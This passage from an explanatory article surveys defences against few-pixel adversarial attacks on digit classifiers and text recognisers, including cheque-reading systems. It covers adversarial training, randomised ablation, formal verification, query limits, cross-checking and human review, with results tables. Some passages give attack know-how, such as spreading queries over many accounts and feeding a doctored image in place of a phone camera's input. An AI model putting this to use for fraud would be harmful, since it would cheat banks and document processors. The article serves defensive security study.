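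These attacks appear to have targeted the classifier without the defence. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran three more attacks that took the defence into account. One averages the gradient over random variations of the image (EOT). Another replaces steps that have no useful gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA), much as the straight-through estimator does for binarisation. The third combines the two. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

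| Attack | Digits, no defence | Digits, defended | Letters, no defence | Letters, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1% | 9.2% | 97.7% | 28.3% |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.7% | 36.6% | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| BPDA | 99.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 84.5% |

An informed attacker would choose BPDA, which succeeded on more than four fifths of the images, so EOT's low success rate is weak evidence that TopoReformer offers protection. The combined attack did much worse than BPDA alone, although it includes BPDA. This suggests that the combined attack was badly tuned, and a better-tuned version might succeed more often than BPDA.

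Kumar and colleagues also tested five word recognisers against FAWA, the attack that hides its changes in a watermark. For this test, they cut each word into characters, cleaned each character separately and put the word back together. They left out the Reformer to keep the system fast.

| Recogniser | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Character accuracy, no defence | Character accuracy, defended |
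|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% |

The attack still worked on 44% to 88% of the words, even though it was apparently not adapted to the defence. Cutting words into characters also brings back the risk of cutting in the wrong place, a risk that line recognisers avoid.

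None of the tests used pixel flips. An autoencoder might smooth away a bump on a stroke, or it might finish closing a half-closed gap and so help the attack. Finding out would require running SCAR or Pointwise against the whole system.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of the network in each round of training, then trains it to read the altered images correctly. If the attack takes 20 steps, it alone needs roughly 20 times as much computation as an ordinary round of training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this the standard defence. Its network kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks in the paper's tests.

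Those attacks changed many pixels slightly. The same kind of training produced the hardened network in the first table, which the Pointwise attack fooled by changing a median of four pixels. Schott and colleagues conclude that this network is less robust to few-pixel changes than an undefended one. Its training included no pixel changes larger than 0.3, so it did not prepare the network for a full flip.

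The obvious defence, training on images with a few completely changed pixels, may produce a network that resists the attack used in training far better than it resists random search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed this gap for sAT and sTRADES on colour photographs.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a small network for reading handwritten MNIST digits with a version trained further against few-pixel changes. Both versions were tested on the same number of digits. With five pixels, a gradient attack fooled the original on 31 of the 99 digits it read correctly, and the retrained version on 30 of 100. But Deng and colleagues could prove that 61 digits were safe on the retrained network, compared with 47 on the original. The extra training seems to have made robustness easier to prove without increasing it much.

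No published work appears to test sparse adversarial training on a recogniser that reads whole words. Such a test would be harder to set up than one on digits, because the attacker can add, remove or replace letters anywhere in the line. Training may also help only with the kinds of change it includes, as ArmorOCR's uneven results on hard-to-read text suggest.

### Voting on mostly hidden images

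All the defences so far depend on tests with known attacks. Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi developed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Choose s pixels of the image at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify what is left with a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with different random choices, and return the label with the most votes.

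If an attacker changes only a few pixels, most of the copies will not show any of them. Those copies are the same as before the attack, so their votes cannot change. For an image of d pixels, of which r have changed, the share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, s)/C(d, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attacker can take away at most this share of the votes. If the correct label has a share of more than 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to those r pixels.

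If an image has nine pixels and each copy shows two of them, there are 36 possible pairs. Any given pixel appears in eight of these, so changing one pixel affects 8/36, or 22%, of the copies. If the label "4" has 75% of the votes, it keeps at least 53% and the reading is safe. Changing two pixels affects 15/36, or 42%, of the copies. The share for "4" could then fall to 33%, so the guarantee no longer holds, though the reading may still be correct.

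Choosing how many pixels to show involves a trade-off, which Levine and Feizi measured on MNIST. The last column gives the number of changed pixels that at least half of the test digits provably withstand.

| Pixels shown, out of 784 | Accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The network often misreads the copies if too few pixels are visible, but showing too many lets the attacker's changes appear in too many copies. At 45 visible pixels, eight changed pixels affect 37.8% of the copies, so the correct label needs 87.8% of the votes. Twelve changed pixels affect 51%, so no guarantee is possible even if every copy agrees.

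This method guarantees few digits when many more pixels can change. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) includes results on MNIST for changes to any 25 pixels. The best setting guaranteed 7.6% of the digits, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 32%. A high guarantee at this level would not always be desirable either, since Tramèr and colleagues made many digits look like different ones to people by changing about 25 pixels.

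Attacks usually have to change more pixels than the proven limit. When Levine and Feizi attacked the system with Pointwise, the median attack needed 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the better version of ABS. They tested only 275 digits because each reading takes 10,000 runs of the network. The defence also lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and each guarantee holds with only 95% confidence because the system estimates the votes from a random sample. *Box-NN*, a method in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), avoids the random sampling and gives better guarantees on MNIST for most numbers of changed pixels, but it also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

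Whole words or amounts would be harder to protect by voting than single digits. Suppose each copy shows about 6% of the pixels, and 97% of the copies read any one digit correctly. The vote is then guaranteed to read a single digit correctly even if up to ten pixels are changed. If the errors are independent, only 0.97⁶, or 83%, of the copies read a six-digit amount correctly, and the guarantee falls to six pixels across the whole amount.

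### Proving that no few-pixel attack exists

Verification software tries to prove that no change to a given number of pixels would alter how an ordinary, unmodified network reads a particular image. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST digit, and each pixel can take any shade, so the software has to rule out many possibilities at once.

Verification software can prove that changing any two pixels is safe by checking larger sets of pixels that together contain every pair. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If no change to the pixels in a set can cause an error, then changing only two of them cannot cause one either. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) applies this idea to whole images. When the software cannot prove that a set is safe, it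 splits the set into smaller ones, and it solves the problem exactly for the smallest sets.

In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) made the proofs easier by counting only as many changes as the attacker may make. In the earlier example of a "4" with a margin of 1.9, the four largest gains were 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Changing all four pixels would cause an error, but an attacker limited to two can lower the margin by at most 1.1, so the whole set is safe from two-pixel attacks. For a neural network, the software calculates limits on these gains instead of exact values.

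Exact results for five MNIST networks show that changing one pixel to any shade could fool each network on only one to five of the 94 to 99 digits it read correctly. By contrast, flipping one pixel was enough to change the reading of about half of the words in the Tesseract experiment.

Deng and colleagues extended the proofs to six pixels in November 2026. Their software can also start by assuming that certain pixels have changed. For example, if it proves that no attack involving pixels 3 and 7 can work, it can skip every larger set of pixels that contains both. The table shows results for 100 digits on five of their networks. Where there are two numbers, the first is the number of digits proved safe and the second is the number that no known attack has broken, so the true number of safe digits lies between them.

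| Network | Read correctly | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (bfc1) | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| The same, retrained (afc5) | 100 | 89 | 80 | 61–70 | 29–60 |
| Convolutional (bcv1) | 98 | 87 | 81 | 69–73 | 49–64 |
| Convolutional (bcv2) | 94 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| Convolutional (bcv3) | 99 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |

For three pixels, every digit is either proven safe or successfully attacked on all five networks. For six, 46 digits on the first network are neither, and it is unknown how many of them are safe. These networks look more robust than the CNN that Vanilla-SCAR fooled on 80% of the digits with at most seven flips, but the networks and images were different, and the number of safe digits falls quickly with each extra pixel.

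Each successful proof against five-pixel changes took an average of 75 seconds for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones, on a server with four powerful graphics processors. Larger networks take much longer. Deng and colleagues tried only ten digits on an MNIST network with about 35,000 neurons, and proved eight of them safe from three-pixel changes, taking 793 seconds for each. Proofs for a line recogniser would also have to cover much larger images and every possible output string.

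A guarantee can be useful even when the system only has the altered image. If the attacker changed at most five pixels, and the software proves that changing up to five pixels of the image it received would not alter the reading, then the recogniser would have read the original the same way. The bank or office could accept such images automatically and send the rest to a person. The reading could still be wrong, because the recogniser may have misread the original too.

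### Hiding confidence values

Defences outside the recogniser often take less work. SCAR needs confidence values to choose which pixels to flip, so a service that returns only the text would stop it in its present form. The service could still use those values internally to flag doubtful readings, but customers could no longer set their own confidence threshold, which matters if errors harm some of them far more than others.

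Hiding the scores doesn't prevent attacks, since Pointwise would still work with only the label. It may force an attacker to use more flips, which are easier to see. It does nothing against someone who has a copy of the software or who prepares the image on a different recogniser.

### Limiting queries

The cheque attack used an average of 10,372 queries for each high-confidence success. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, one success would take about seven months, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in just over two days. SimBA needs fewer queries, at most 785 for a digit.

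A simple limit on submissions also inconveniences a company that scans thousands of invoices a day. The service could instead count submissions that are nearly identical to earlier ones, since most customers have little reason to submit hundreds of versions of the same page. To do this, the service would have to store or summarise the images, which may contain private information. An attacker could also add harmless changes elsewhere on the page to make the versions look less alike.

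Requiring customers to photograph a paper document offers less protection than it seems to. Balkanski and colleagues note that an attacker can replace a phone's camera input with an image file of their choice, and that this is easy on Android. The altered pixels then reach the bank without being printed or photographed. A bank could ask for the paper cheque when an amount is large, but customers would then lose the convenience that mobile deposits are meant to provide.

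### Comparing readings

Requiring the figures and words on a cheque to match left the attacker with 19 successes out of 111, although the limit on queries may also have kept that number low. For documents that state each amount only once, a company could run two different recognisers on the same image. The images that Song and Shmatikov made for Tesseract did not fool the other systems they tried, so the readings would have differed.

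Running two recognisers takes more computation than running one, and they will disagree about some unaltered documents. If each misreads a different 2% of the pages, people have to check about 4% of them. Comparing the readings also gives weaker protection if both models were trained on the same data, or if one model produces both readings. An attacker who can query both systems can search for an error they share, as in the cheque attack.

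### Checking whether the text makes sense

A dictionary check misses errors that form real words, as in the Tesseract experiment, and wrongly flags surnames and product codes. A language model could check the whole sentence, but it might change unusual text that is already correct.

Numbers allow stricter checks. Suppose a company adds a final digit to every invoice number so that all the digits add up to a multiple of ten. The number 401 becomes 4015. If the recogniser reads it as 7015, the sum is 13 and the system rejects it. This check catches any error in a single digit, so the attacker has to change at least two digits and keep the sum a multiple of ten, for example by making the recogniser read 4015 as 7012. Comparing an invoice's total with the sum of its lines works similarly. Neither check helps with a handwritten amount that appears nowhere else.

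### Human review

A person looking at the image will normally read the original text, because the attack is designed to leave it legible. Human review is therefore the most general of these defences, but it is also the most expensive per page, so companies tend to review only the readings that the software flags.

The most dangerous errors may never be flagged for review. In the cheque experiment, about three quarters of the successful attacks produced the same wrong amount in both fields with confidence of at least 50%. Reviewing a random 5% of cheques would catch only one in twenty of these. Reviewing every cheque above $1,000 would limit how much an attacker could gain per cheque, but it would miss the change from $401 to $701. Reviewers also need to read the image before seeing the software's answer, or at least compare the two carefully, because someone who checks hundreds of correct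 amounts in a row can easily approve a wrong one.
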